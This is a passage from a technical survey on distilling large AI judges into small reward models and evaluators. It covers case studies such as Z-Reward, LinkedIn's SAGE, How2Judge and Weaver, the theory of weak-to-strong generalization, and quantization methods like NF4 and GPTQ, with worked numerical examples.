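Judges are often more accurate when they reason in writing before scoring, but the reasoning can take hundreds of tokens. One option is to train the student to reason in writing too, which works well for solving problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that small models trained on large models' written reasoning often outperform small models trained directly with reinforcement learning.

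However, critiques did not improve scoring when Zhou and colleagues tested CLoud, which trains the student to write a critique before it scores a response. Their 3-billion-parameter student reached 64.2 on RewardBench with GPT-4o's critiques and 68.1 with Qwen3-14B's, both below the standard recipe. A student this small may write critiques too poor to be useful.

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) let the teacher reason but train the student only on the result. Their reward models score images generated from text prompts. Human annotators rated such images from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on four qualities, including realism and fit to the prompt. The teacher, a 27-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text, learned from these ratings to write its reasoning and then give a score.

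Jin and colleagues use the probability that the teacher assigns to each possible score, rather than the single score it prints. Suppose that, after reasoning about one image, the teacher gives a 10% chance to a score of 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5. For another image, it gives 30%, 60% and 10%. It would most likely print "4" for both, but the average scores are 4.2 and 3.8. The full distribution preserves this difference and also shows how uncertain the teacher is.

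The student, with 9 billion parameters, sees the image and the prompt but none of the reasoning. It learns to match the teacher's distribution q_T with its own distribution q_S:

loss = Σ_s q_T(s) log(q_T(s) / q_S(s))

The student's final score is the probability-weighted average, Σ_s s × q_S(s). For the first image, a student that gives 20%, 50% and 30% to scores of 3, 4 and 5 has a loss of 0.04 and a final score of 4.1. A student that gives 98% to a score of 4 and 1% to each neighboring score would usually output the same score as the teacher, but its loss would be 0.96.

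On pairs of images that human annotators had rated differently, the teacher picked the better image 89.6% of the time and the student 88.6%. The student needs a single output token. Other ways of training the same 9-billion model did worse:

- Training directly on the human scores, without reasoning, gave 74.6%.
- Training on the human scores with the teacher's own method, so that the small model writes its own reasoning, gave 84.0% with about 750 tokens per score.
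- Having the small model write its reasoning while the teacher rated each token gave 83.1%, also with about 750 tokens.

Jin and colleagues think the last method stalls because the teacher can only correct lines of reasoning that the small model produces. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on the human scores without reasoning reached 81.4%, less than the 9-billion-parameter student, so the teacher's size alone does not explain the student's accuracy. All these figures come from the team's own test set, which was annotated under the same guidelines as the training data, so results elsewhere may be lower. The experiments show that the student reproduces the scores that result from the teacher's reasoning, which is enough for a reward model, but they don't show that it has internalized the reasoning itself, as Jin and colleagues say.

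Learning to write a teacher's text can also help a student that never writes it in use. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, had GPT-5 write explanations for 200,000 examples of image editing. Their reward model has two output layers on one shared network, one that learns to score images from human preferences and one that learns to write GPT-5's explanations. Only the scoring layer runs after training, so each score takes no more computation than it would without the explanations.

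On a benchmark of image edits, the model's accuracy was 79.2% when it trained on preferences alone and 85.1% when it also trained on the explanations. When Yang and colleagues replaced the explanations with plain descriptions of the images, accuracy was 82.3%, so roughly half of the gain comes from learning to describe the images. When they shuffled the explanations so that each one accompanied the wrong example, accuracy fell to 68.3%. The text therefore has to match the example, so the language training is unlikely to work only as a general safeguard against forgetting.

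### Distilled judges in use

Three teams have published enough detail to compare a distilled evaluator with both its teacher and people. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn grades its search results. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) introduces How2Judge, which checks step-by-step instructions for errors that would stop a reader from reaching the goal. *Verifine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the written reasoning of models that drive cars. The teams measure agreement differently, so figures in the table are comparable within a row but not between rows.

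| Task | Teacher | Student's parameters | Teacher's agreement with people | Student's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn people search | OpenAI o3 | 8 billion | 0.77 (kappa) | 0.73 (kappa) |
| Step-by-step instructions | GPT-5 | 8 billion | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| Driving | Claude Opus 5 | 2 billion | 0.85 (correlation) | 0.82 (correlation) |

LinkedIn grades each result from 0 to 4 for how well it fits the query. Le and colleagues measure agreement between graders with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In their version, a disagreement of four grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Two human experts reach a kappa of 0.83, which is a practical ceiling for any judge.

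Le and colleagues put much of their work into the teacher. With the first version of the grading policy, the teacher's kappa was 0.67. They examined its disagreements with the experts and found that some came from gaps in the policy and others from experts overlooking evidence in long profiles. Fixing both raised the kappa to 0.77. The student trained on 312,000 of the teacher's grades. Its kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.73 as Le and colleagues added examples of the rarer grades, retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set, and improved the teacher.

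A grade from the teacher model costs 92 times as much as one from the student model, and a human grade costs at least 154 times as much. The student's lower cost lets LinkedIn grade tens of millions of results a day. During one incident, the share of poor matches among the top ten results rose by 40% in a week, while the closest click-based measure barely changed.

For How2Judge, Chang and colleagues had GPT-5 label 73,000 sets of instructions written by a range of models. Evaluating 7,000 sets with GPT-5 costs about $15, so the training labels would have cost roughly $160 at that rate, compared with $3,600 for the human labels on the 200 test cases. Because GPT-5 is this inexpensive, distillation saves little money for a team that needs only one evaluation. The saving becomes important in reinforcement learning, where the evaluator scores every response the policy model generates. An open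 student model also gives repeatable results, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it offers as a service.

The driving evaluator's student answers five yes-or-no questions: whether the planned action follows the instruction, whether it is safe, and whether the reasoning cites visible evidence, covers everything relevant and explains why the evidence calls for the action. The first two answers make up 60% of the score and the other three 40%. If the action does not follow the instruction, the 60% part is zero, even if the action is safe. A plan that follows the instruction but is unsafe, with reasoning that meets the first two of its three criteria, scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.57. The student's developers call it a judge, but it is a reward model because it outputs only numbers.

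The student is about 300 times faster than the teacher, taking 0.07 seconds per example instead of 20.92. However, the student ran on a local GPU while the team reached the teacher over the internet, so the difference partly reflects the connection and the provider's servers. Sending many requests to the teacher in parallel would also reduce the difference in total running time. It is fairer to compare two versions of the student. The version that writes its reasoning takes 2.40 seconds and has a correlation of 0.76 with human scores, compared with 0.82 for the version that answers the five questions directly. This agrees with the Z-Reward result, but with a much smaller student. The student needs regular retraining to stay accurate, as an early version failed almost completely on a later set of harder driving scenes.

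### Why agreement with the teacher differs from agreement with people

How2Judge, which was trained to imitate GPT-5's judgments, gives the same verdict as GPT-5 in 90.5% of the test cases but matches the majority of the human annotators in only 80.5%. Its agreement with the annotators measures how useful its verdicts are, while its agreement with GPT-5 only measures how well it imitates that model.

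Because each verdict is either "failure" or "no failure", the published percentages are enough to calculate how many of the student's errors GPT-5 also makes. In the 200 test cases, GPT-5 matches the human majority 166 times and the student 161 times. The two models disagree in 19 cases, and in each of those exactly one of them matches the humans. Since the student has five fewer matches overall, it must be wrong in 12 of the 19 and right in 7. GPT-5 also makes the other 27 of the student's 39 errors.

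More labels from GPT-5 could help with the 12 errors that only How2Judge makes, but they would tend to reinforce the 27 that both models make. Reducing those shared errors requires a better teacher or some human labels, which is why LinkedIn's work on its grading policy was worthwhile. The 2.5-point gap between How2Judge and GPT-5 is also uncertain. If each of their 19 disagreements were decided by a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur more than a third of the time.

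High agreement with a teacher does not show whether the student is better or worse than the teacher. How2Judge would match the humans in 73.5% of cases if all 19 of its disagreements with GPT-5 were new errors, and in 92.5%, more than GPT-5 itself, if all 19 were corrections. Some students do slightly better than their teachers. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters to rate how sensitive a text is. Its agreement with the average human rating was 0.737 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.716 for its teacher, Mistral Large 3.

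Each further round of distillation can move a model further from people's judgments. LinkedIn's 8-billion-parameter student was still too slow to rank live search results, so Le and colleagues used it as the teacher for a pruned model that started from 0.6 billion parameters and outputs one token. They report a kappa of 0.767 for this model, but that measures agreement with the 8-billion student, not with people. In two live experiments, the small model reduced the share of poor matches in job alerts by 29% and 51%, but the 8-billion student also graded those matches. The small model also raised LinkedIn's daily active users by 0.12% and 0.13%. These small increases are the only evidence for the model that does not depend on its teacher's grades.

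## When a student outperforms its teacher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the same accuracy. To do better, a student has to be right in most of the cases where it disagrees with its teacher. How2Judge was right in only 7 of its 19 disagreements with GPT-5, so it was slightly less accurate overall.

There are four main ways a student could outperform a teacher that labels its training data. Training can average out the teacher's random errors, the labels can combine several teachers, the developer can add labels from another source, or the student can specialize in one task while the teacher remains a generalist.

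### Random errors cancel, shared biases don't

Suppose a teacher compares 100 pairs of programs. Each pair has one working program and one with a bug, and the bug is of the same kind in every pair. The teacher prefers the working program in 80 pairs and errs at random on the other 20. A student that memorized every pair would reproduce those errors, but a student that detects only the bug has to give all 100 pairs the same margin. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when σ(margin) = 0.8, which is a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The teacher's errors make this margin smaller, but it is still positive, so the student ranks all 100 pairs correctly.

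Combining several teachers can cancel out some of their errors in a similar way. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. A majority vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and a student that learned to match the vote would be more accurate than any single judge.

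Now suppose that all three judges always choose the longer answer, and that the longer answer is worse in 20% of pairs. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but they are all wrong about the same pairs, so the majority vote is also right only 80% of the time. The student learns the same bias because "choose the longer answer" fits every label, and more labels from the same judges would not correct it.

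Real judges probably fall between these cases. Suppose a shared bias misleads all three judges on 10% of pairs, and each judge also errs independently on one ninth of the rest. Each judge is again right 80% of the time, and the majority vote is right 86.9% of the time. Adding more judges with the same bias cannot raise this above 90%.

Averaging can even strengthen a bias. If a teacher leans slightly toward long answers, a student that averages over its labels may choose the long answer almost every time. Zhou and colleagues tested their RM-Distiller students on EvalBiasBench, a set of comparisons designed to expose common biases in evaluators. On the comparisons about length, GPT-4o was right 44.1% of the time, a student trained on GPT-4o's choices with the standard recipe 5.9%, and the RM-Distiller student 17.7%. The percentages suggest that there were only 17 of these comparisons, so this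 is weak evidence, but it fits the example with the bugs.

### What the theory guarantees

The simplest setting for studying these effects is self-distillation, in which the student has the same design as its teacher and trains on the teacher's predictions. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) analyzes it for linear regression, where each label is the true value plus random noise and a penalty keeps the model's weights small. The student learns from a mixture of the original labels and the teacher's predictions. Relying more on the predictions makes the result less sensitive to the noise in its training set (lower variance) but moves it further from the truth on average (higher bias). The teacher's predictions become more useful as the labels get noisier.

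A model with a single weight shows the tradeoff. Let the true weight be 1, and suppose that without a penalty, training would produce 1 + e, where e is random with mean 0 and variance v. The penalty shrinks whatever training produces by 10%, so the teacher's weight is 0.9(1 + e). A student that trains only on the teacher's predictions, with the same penalty, shrinks the weight again, to 0.81(1 + e). The expected squared errors are

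teacher: 0.1² + 0.81v

student: 0.19² + 0.656v

Distillation reduces the error from 0.415 for the teacher to 0.364 for the student when labels are noisy (v = 0.5), but increases it from 0.051 to 0.069 when labels are cleaner (v = 0.05).

In this example, a stronger penalty would have given the teacher the same result without a student. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a student can compensate for a teacher whose penalty is too weak. Some of the gains from self-distillation may therefore arise only because the teacher was poorly tuned.

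In classification, self-distillation works like averaging the labels of similar examples, according to *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024). After a few rounds, the student can give the true label the highest probability even for a mislabeled example. Under the paper's assumptions, each extra round lets the student reach perfect accuracy with a higher rate of wrong labels in its training data.

Research on weak-to-strong generalization, which means training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, provides a more general guarantee. For squared error, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that

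student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Here, a model's error measures how far its scores are from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. If the misfit is zero, the student has copied the teacher's scores and is no more accurate than the teacher.

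Geometrically, the scoring functions that the student could learn form a region, and the teacher is a point outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the teacher. The theorem assumes that the region contains the truth and is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in it is also in it. Lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth then form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

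For example, suppose a teacher scores every long answer 0.2 too high and every short answer 0.2 too low, and half of the answers at each quality level are long. The teacher's squared error is 0.04. A student that can't detect length can only learn the teacher's average score at each quality level, which is the correct score. Its misfit to the teacher is 0.04 and its error is zero. Actual reward models can detect length easily, so they would learn this teacher's bias.

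The assumption that the student can represent the truth is a serious limitation for compressed evaluators. A student too small to follow its teacher will disagree with it often, but many of the disagreements will be new errors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also has a version of the theorem, with a looser guarantee, for students that cannot represent the truth exactly and that see a limited number of labels.

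Two later papers extend the result. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) covers classification, measuring misfit by KL divergence, and finds that the gains in its text and image experiments match the misfit well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the assumption of a convex region and shows that a student can gain by matching the average of many possible teachers instead of the one it learned from. If every possible teacher has the same squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, one teacher's expected error is 0.05, while the error of their average is 0.01. The student's gain of 0.04 again equals its misfit. However, the paper finds that larger students can get closer to this average, so small students may gain less.

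Moniri and Hassani identify another mechanism that favors large students. A student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and use its own broader pretraining for features the teacher cannot capture. A small evaluator usually has less pretraining than its teacher. The training methods may improve quickly, though. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built AI agents that ran their own experiments on weak-to-strong training and outperformed human researchers.

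### Adding labels that the teacher did not supply

RM-Distiller gives a fairly direct test of whether outside labels help. Zhou and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter student in two settings. In one, all the labels came from the teacher. In the other, the answer pairs and labels came from a public preference dataset, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the teacher agreed with the label. The teacher still provided scores and edited answers. The table compares the students with their teachers. The RM-Bench figures are averages over its easy, normal and hard comparisons.

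| Evaluator | RewardBench (GPT-4o) | RM-Bench (GPT-4o) | RewardBench (Qwen3-14B) | RM-Bench (Qwen3-14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.4 | 67.6 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| Student, teacher's labels only | 79.5 | 61.1 | 80.2 | 62.7 |
| Student, with existing labels | 83.6 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 66.4 |

Both students score below their teachers on RewardBench and RM-Bench when trained with only the teacher's labels. When trained with the existing labels, they score slightly above their teachers on RewardBench but still below them on RM-Bench.

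Keeping only the pairs on which two sources agree can make the labels much more accurate. If the teacher is right on 80% of pairs, the dataset's labels are right on 90%, and their errors are independent, then both are right on 72% of pairs and both are wrong on 2%. The filter keeps these pairs, 74% of the total, and about 97% of their labels are correct. It also removes every pair for which the teacher was wrong and the label was right, so the student is trained on few direct corrections of its teacher's mistakes.

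The student needed both the existing labels and RM-Distiller's heavier use of the teacher to outperform its teacher. A student trained on the existing labels with the standard Bradley-Terry loss scored 73.8 on RewardBench, below the students that had only their teacher's labels. Six other distillation methods also fell short of the teacher when Zhou and colleagues ran them with the existing labels. The settings with existing labels and teacher labels also use different answer pairs, so some of the improvement may come from better pairs rather than better labels.

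The students' lead on RewardBench comes mostly from the reasoning section. With the existing labels, GPT-4o's student scored 86.9 on reasoning, against GPT-4o's 75.1, but trailed by 3.4 points on ordinary chat and 6.4 on difficult chat. Qwen3-14B's student led its teacher by 9.3 points on reasoning. The existing labels do not explain this advantage, because the students were already well ahead on reasoning when trained with only their teachers' labels (87.4 and 89.0).

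One possible explanation is that the students learned to recognize features of the writing that happen to go with correct answers on RewardBench. The results on RM-Bench are consistent with this, since one model usually writes both answers there. The students with outside labels were about 2 points behind their teachers when the two answers also had the same style, and 6 and 12 points behind when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The outside labels did reduce the preference for elaborate answers, raising accuracy on these hard comparisons by 9.8 points for GPT-4o's student and by 5.9 for Qwen3-14B's.

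Results on other tests are also mixed. On IFBench, which tests whether evaluators detect the specific constraints in an instruction, the students scored 57.9 and 57.7, above their teachers' 50.8 and 54.2. On EvalBiasBench as a whole, the students scored 57.5 and 63.8, below their teachers' 70.0 and 75.0. Zhou and colleagues turned off Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode when they used it as a teacher, so a student that outscored it would not necessarily outscore the same model with reasoning on.

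### FrugalScore: five wins on one measure

Kamal Eddine and colleagues trained twelve FrugalScore students, three for each of four teachers, and tested each one against three kinds of human rating. Five students beat their teachers, all on the pyramid score for summaries. To calculate a pyramid score, people list the important pieces of content in the reference summaries and count how many the new summary includes. Responsiveness is a human rating of a summary's content and readability together. For each of the five students, the table gives the teacher's correlation with human ratings and then the student's, both multiplied by 100.

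| Teacher | Student's parameters | Pyramid score | Responsiveness | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore with BERT-Base | 4.4 million | 64.7, 64.9 | 54.7, 53.5 | 41.9, 38.4 |
| BERTScore with BERT-Base | 42 million | 64.7, 64.8 | 54.7, 54.2 | 41.9, 41.9 |
| BERTScore with DeBERTa-XLarge | 29 million | 64.5, 66.0 | 56.0, 54.9 | 44.5, 41.5 |
| BERTScore with DeBERTa-XLarge | 42 million | 64.5, 65.5 | 56.0, 54.9 | 44.5, 43.0 |
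| MoverScore | 4.4 million | 66.5, 67.3 | 55.4, 55.1 | 44.0, 39.8 |

None of the twelve students beat its teacher on responsiveness or translation. The wins over BERTScore with BERT-Base are too small to mean much. The smallest student's lead of 0.2 points is an average over four years of test data, and the student trailed its teacher in two of them. The two wins over DeBERTa-XLarge, at 1.5 and 1.0 points, are more convincing. Many of the training pairs were summaries of the same article, which may have made the students better at measuring shared content and worse at judging readability, but Kamal Eddine and colleagues did not test this.

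Fine-tuning on human ratings produced a much larger gain, putting the 29-million-parameter student more than 4 points ahead of its teacher, BERTScore with BERT-Base, on pyramid scores. The student outperformed the teacher in eleven of the twelve combinations of training year and test year. As with RM-Distiller, the student clearly outperforms its teacher only when trained on both kinds of labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BERTScore, which was not trained on human ratings.

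### Weaver: combining many weak evaluators

Weaver combines many evaluators into one good teacher using almost no labeled data. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) used 33 open reward models and judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and Weaver had to select a correct one.

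Weaver first turns each evaluator's scores into votes of "correct" or "incorrect". It then discards evaluators that mark almost all or almost no answers correct, which in one experiment raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Next, it estimates the accuracy of the remaining evaluators from how often they agree. Two good evaluators with independent errors will agree often, while a poor one will agree with the others little more often than chance. Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate what share of the answers is correct.

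A case with three evaluators can be solved by hand. If evaluators with accuracies p and q err independently, and are equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, their rate of agreement a satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 59%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.18. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2p_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.18 = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 90%. B's is then 80% and C's is 65%. Weaver solves the same kind of equations for all its evaluators at once, with separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers.

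Finally, Weaver uses Bayes' rule to combine the votes. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and A rejects an answer that B and C approve. These votes have probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.052 if the answer is correct and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.063 if it is not. The answer therefore has a 45% chance of being correct, so A's vote outweighs the other two.

Shared biases are a problem here too. If B and C both favor long answers, they will agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and Weaver will give them too much weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added evaluator helped less than the one before, which they attribute partly to biases the evaluators share on hard questions.

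Weaver selected a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer and 72.2% for choosing the most common one. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.7% with a single answer. Weaver also beat the best of its evaluators on two of the three benchmarks for which Saad-Falcon and colleagues report both scores. It scored 72.1% against 61.1% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 90.2% against 81.8% on MMLU Pro. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the best single reward model did slightly better, with 94.4% against Weaver's 93.4%.

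Much of the gain seems to come from the number of evaluators rather than how Weaver weights them. In the distillation experiments, a plain average of the evaluators' scores reached 85.3% across the four benchmarks, compared with 87.9% for Weaver. Most of the difference came from GPQA.

Running 33 evaluators on every answer is expensive, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues distilled Weaver into ModernBERT-Large, a language model with about 400 million parameters. It reads a question and an answer and learns to predict the probability that Weaver assigned. Its accuracy depends heavily on how many of a benchmark's questions Weaver had labeled for training:

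| Benchmark | First answer | Student, 5% of data | Student, 20% | Student, 80% | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 83.9 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 42.6 | 52.7 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 93.1 | 94.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.2 |

When trained on 80% of the data, the student scores lower on all four benchmarks than Weaver, the combination of models that labeled its training data. On GPQA and MMLU Pro, it still outperforms each of those models individually. When trained on 5% of the data, it does no better than taking the first answer.

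The paper puts the share of Weaver's performance that the student keeps at 98.2% in some passages and 98.7% in others, and an earlier summary (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025, *Weaver*) puts it at "up to 98.7%". The figures in the table give between 97.3% and 98.1%. All these percentages make the student look better because they include questions that the first answer gets right without any evaluator. The student keeps about 90% of Weaver's improvement over the first answer.

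It is also surprising that such a small model can recognize correct answers to graduate-level science questions after training on only about 500 questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe an 80:20 split of the data but do not say whether all the answers to a question stay in the same part of the split. If they do not, the student could partly memorize which final answer Weaver favored for each question, and would then do worse on new questions.

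Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver uses 35.35 exaFLOPs per question and the student uses 1.01 (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). They call this a saving of 99.97%, but it is 97.1%, or a factor of 35. The discrepancy probably arises because both totals include the compute used to generate the 100 answers. According to the paper, the student adds 0.57% to that compute. If generation takes about 1 exaFLOP, the student takes about 0.006 and Weaver's evaluators about 34, so the saving on evaluation alone is more than 99.9%. The total compute per question falls by about 97%, because a developer who uses the student still has to generate the 100 answers.

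### When the policy model outperforms the teacher

*Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards: Can Smaller Language Models Surpass Larger Ones?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports some experiments in which a smaller student model surpasses its teacher. However, that student is a policy model, and the distilled reward model is used only to train it.

Zhang and colleagues start with unlabeled questions, and the teacher answers each one many times. If more than 70% of its attempts give the same final answer, that answer becomes the pseudo-label, a stand-in for the correct answer. The policy model first trains on teacher responses that match the pseudo-labels. It then writes 30 responses to each question. Responses that match the pseudo-label count as right and the others as wrong.

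The reward model starts as a copy of the policy model. It learns to score the policy model's correct responses above its incorrect ones, and the teacher's correct responses above both, on the assumption that the teacher's reasoning is more reliable even when the final answers match. The policy model then trains against the reward model with PPO. A response without a recognizable final answer gets a reward of −5, and one that contradicts the pseudo-label gets at most zero.

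With a Llama teacher of 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter policy model answered 83.0% of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 81.0% for the teacher. On MMLU-Pro the two were practically tied, at 40.02% and 39.88%. The policy model's advantage did not carry over to GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, where it scored 64.2% and the teacher 68.2%. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher, no policy model came close to its teacher on any of the three benchmarks.

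Majority voting probably explains part of the win. The policy model learned from the teacher's majority answers, which should be more accurate than single attempts, but Zhang and colleagues scored the teacher on single attempts. Scoring the teacher's majority answers would be a stricter comparison. Reinforcement learning clearly contributed too, since training only on the teacher's filtered responses gave 79.9% on GSM8K.

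The reward models were only 66% to 76% accurate at telling the policy model's right responses from its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues did not compare this with how well the teacher judged the same responses, so their experiments do not show whether the distilled evaluator is better than its teacher. But the results suggest that even a fairly inaccurate evaluator can improve a policy model, at least when its scores are also checked against pseudo-labels during training.

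Training the evaluator on the responses it will score also helps. With the 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter policy model, a reward model trained only on the teacher's responses raised accuracy on GSM8K from 61.4% to 62.9%. One trained mainly on the policy model's responses raised it to 64.1%.

### How much is due to distillation

Some small evaluators score well without a teacher, so a good score alone is not evidence for distillation. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan trained specialized models, called TinyRM, directly on public preference data. Much of their success comes from specialization. Even the specialists with 150 million parameters averaged 78.4 on RewardBench, higher than the 400-million-parameter model trained on chat, reasoning and safety together.

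Pan also tuned each specialist separately. The best chat model kept 26 of its layers fixed during training, while the best safety model kept only 7. Only the reasoning models used DoRA, which restricts training to a small number of added parameters. The gap between the specialists and the general model therefore comes from tuning as well as specialization. A developer who uses the specialists also has to know which kind of prompt each one is scoring. Pan tried averaging the specialists' weights into one general model, but it did not perform well in every domain.

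TinyRM probably also benefited from receiving both responses together. Pan argues that developers can arrange their applications to suit this format. Best-of-16 would then take at least 15 comparisons, so the model would process at least 30 responses in total instead of 16. This would use up some of the compute that a small model saves.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models owe more to data than to a teacher. The smallest slightly outscores an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, but that model was not its teacher. Zhou and colleagues list 40 million training examples for the new series' 8-billion-parameter version and 80,000 for the older model. Language models helped curate the new data, so some of their judgment passed into the reward models, but its contribution can't be measured without a version trained only on human labels.

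A small, specialized reward model can outperform larger general-purpose models trained on more data. Zhou and colleagues compared several reward models on 1,000 Arabic preference pairs whose labels GPT-5 had checked. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model was right 81.3% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter student trained with RM-Distiller on 10,000 prompts from the same Arabic dataset reached 85.4%, while the standard recipe reached 72.2% with the same number of prompts. Zhou and colleagues do not report a score for the teacher, Qwen3-14B, so it is unclear whether the student outperformed it.

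## Quantization: storing an evaluator in fewer bits

Distillation produces a new, smaller model. Quantization keeps the original network and stores its weights in fewer bits, which usually takes little or no training. The memory that the weights occupy is

bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight / 8

Most developers now release models with 16 bits per weight. The table shows what three sizes of evaluator need.

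| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 0.4 billion | 0.8 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.2 GB |

The memory saving matters most when it lets a model fit on one GPU. A 70-billion-parameter evaluator needs at least two 80 GB data-center GPUs at 16 bits, but only one at 4 bits. Using one GPU avoids exchanging intermediate results between GPUs, which can speed up a model more than the quantization itself does, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026). An evaluator with 0.4 billion parameters already fits on almost any GPU, so it benefits little from the saving.

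Actual savings are smaller than the table suggests, because quantized models store extra numbers for decoding the weights and usually keep a few layers at 16 bits. In *QeRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with quantized models, a 4-bit format reduced a 7-billion-parameter language model from 15.2 GB to 5.9 GB, which is 39% of the original size instead of the expected 25%. A running evaluator also needs memory for its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each text.

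### Scale, zero point and rounding

A 4-bit integer has 16 possible values, 0 to 15. To store a group of weights that range from α to β, the software calculates

scale: s = (β − α) / 15

zero point: z = round(−α / s)

stored integer: q = round(w / s + z)

recovered weight: s × (q − z)

The scale is the distance between neighboring levels, and the zero point is the integer that stands for a weight of zero. For the weights −0.50, −0.11, 0.24 and 1.00, the scale is 1.5/15 = 0.1 and the zero point is 0.5/0.1 = 5.

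| Weight | w / s + z | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| −0.11 | 3.9 | 4 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.24 | 7.4 | 7 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| 1.00 | 15.0 | 15 | 1.00 | 0 |

One large weight can make the others much less precise. If the last weight were 7.00, the scale would be 0.5 and the zero point 1, and both middle weights would become zero. Quantizers therefore divide a layer's weights into small groups, each with its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds only 0.125 bits per weight.

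### How the main methods differ

Round-to-nearest applies this procedure and does nothing else, often with the zero point fixed at zero.

NF4 also rounds each weight to the nearest level, but its 16 levels are unevenly spaced. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so NF4 has more levels near zero, where most weights lie. NF4 comes from QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning quantized models, and some researchers call the quantization QLoRA too. The software uses a lookup table to convert each stored value back to 16 bits before multiplying.

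LLM.int8() quantizes both weights and activations to 8 bits so that the GPU can multiply integers directly. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* that some activations are up to 100 times larger than average. Activations this large would cause the same problem as the weight of 7.00, so LLM.int8() separates out the features that contain them and processes those features at 16 bits.

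GPTQ tries to preserve what each layer computes instead of the individual weights. If W is a layer's weight matrix and X holds the inputs that the layer receives on some sample texts, GPTQ looks for quantized weights Ŵ that minimize

layer error = ‖WX − ŴX‖²

which is the sum of the squared changes in the layer's outputs. It quantizes the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. Suppose two weights, 0.24 and 0.33, always receive the same input x, and the levels are 0.1 apart. The correct output is 0.57x. Round-to-nearest gives 0.2x + 0.3x = 0.5x. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.2, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.37 to 0.4. The output is 0.6x, which is closer, even though the second weight has moved further from its original value.

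Lower error in each layer does not guarantee a better evaluator. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) compared GPTQ with round-to-nearest on 24 layers from three reward models. GPTQ had the lower error in every layer, typically by a factor of three to five. Yet the 1-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score fell from 88.4 at 16 bits to 84.2 with GPTQ, but only to 86.9 with round-to-nearest.

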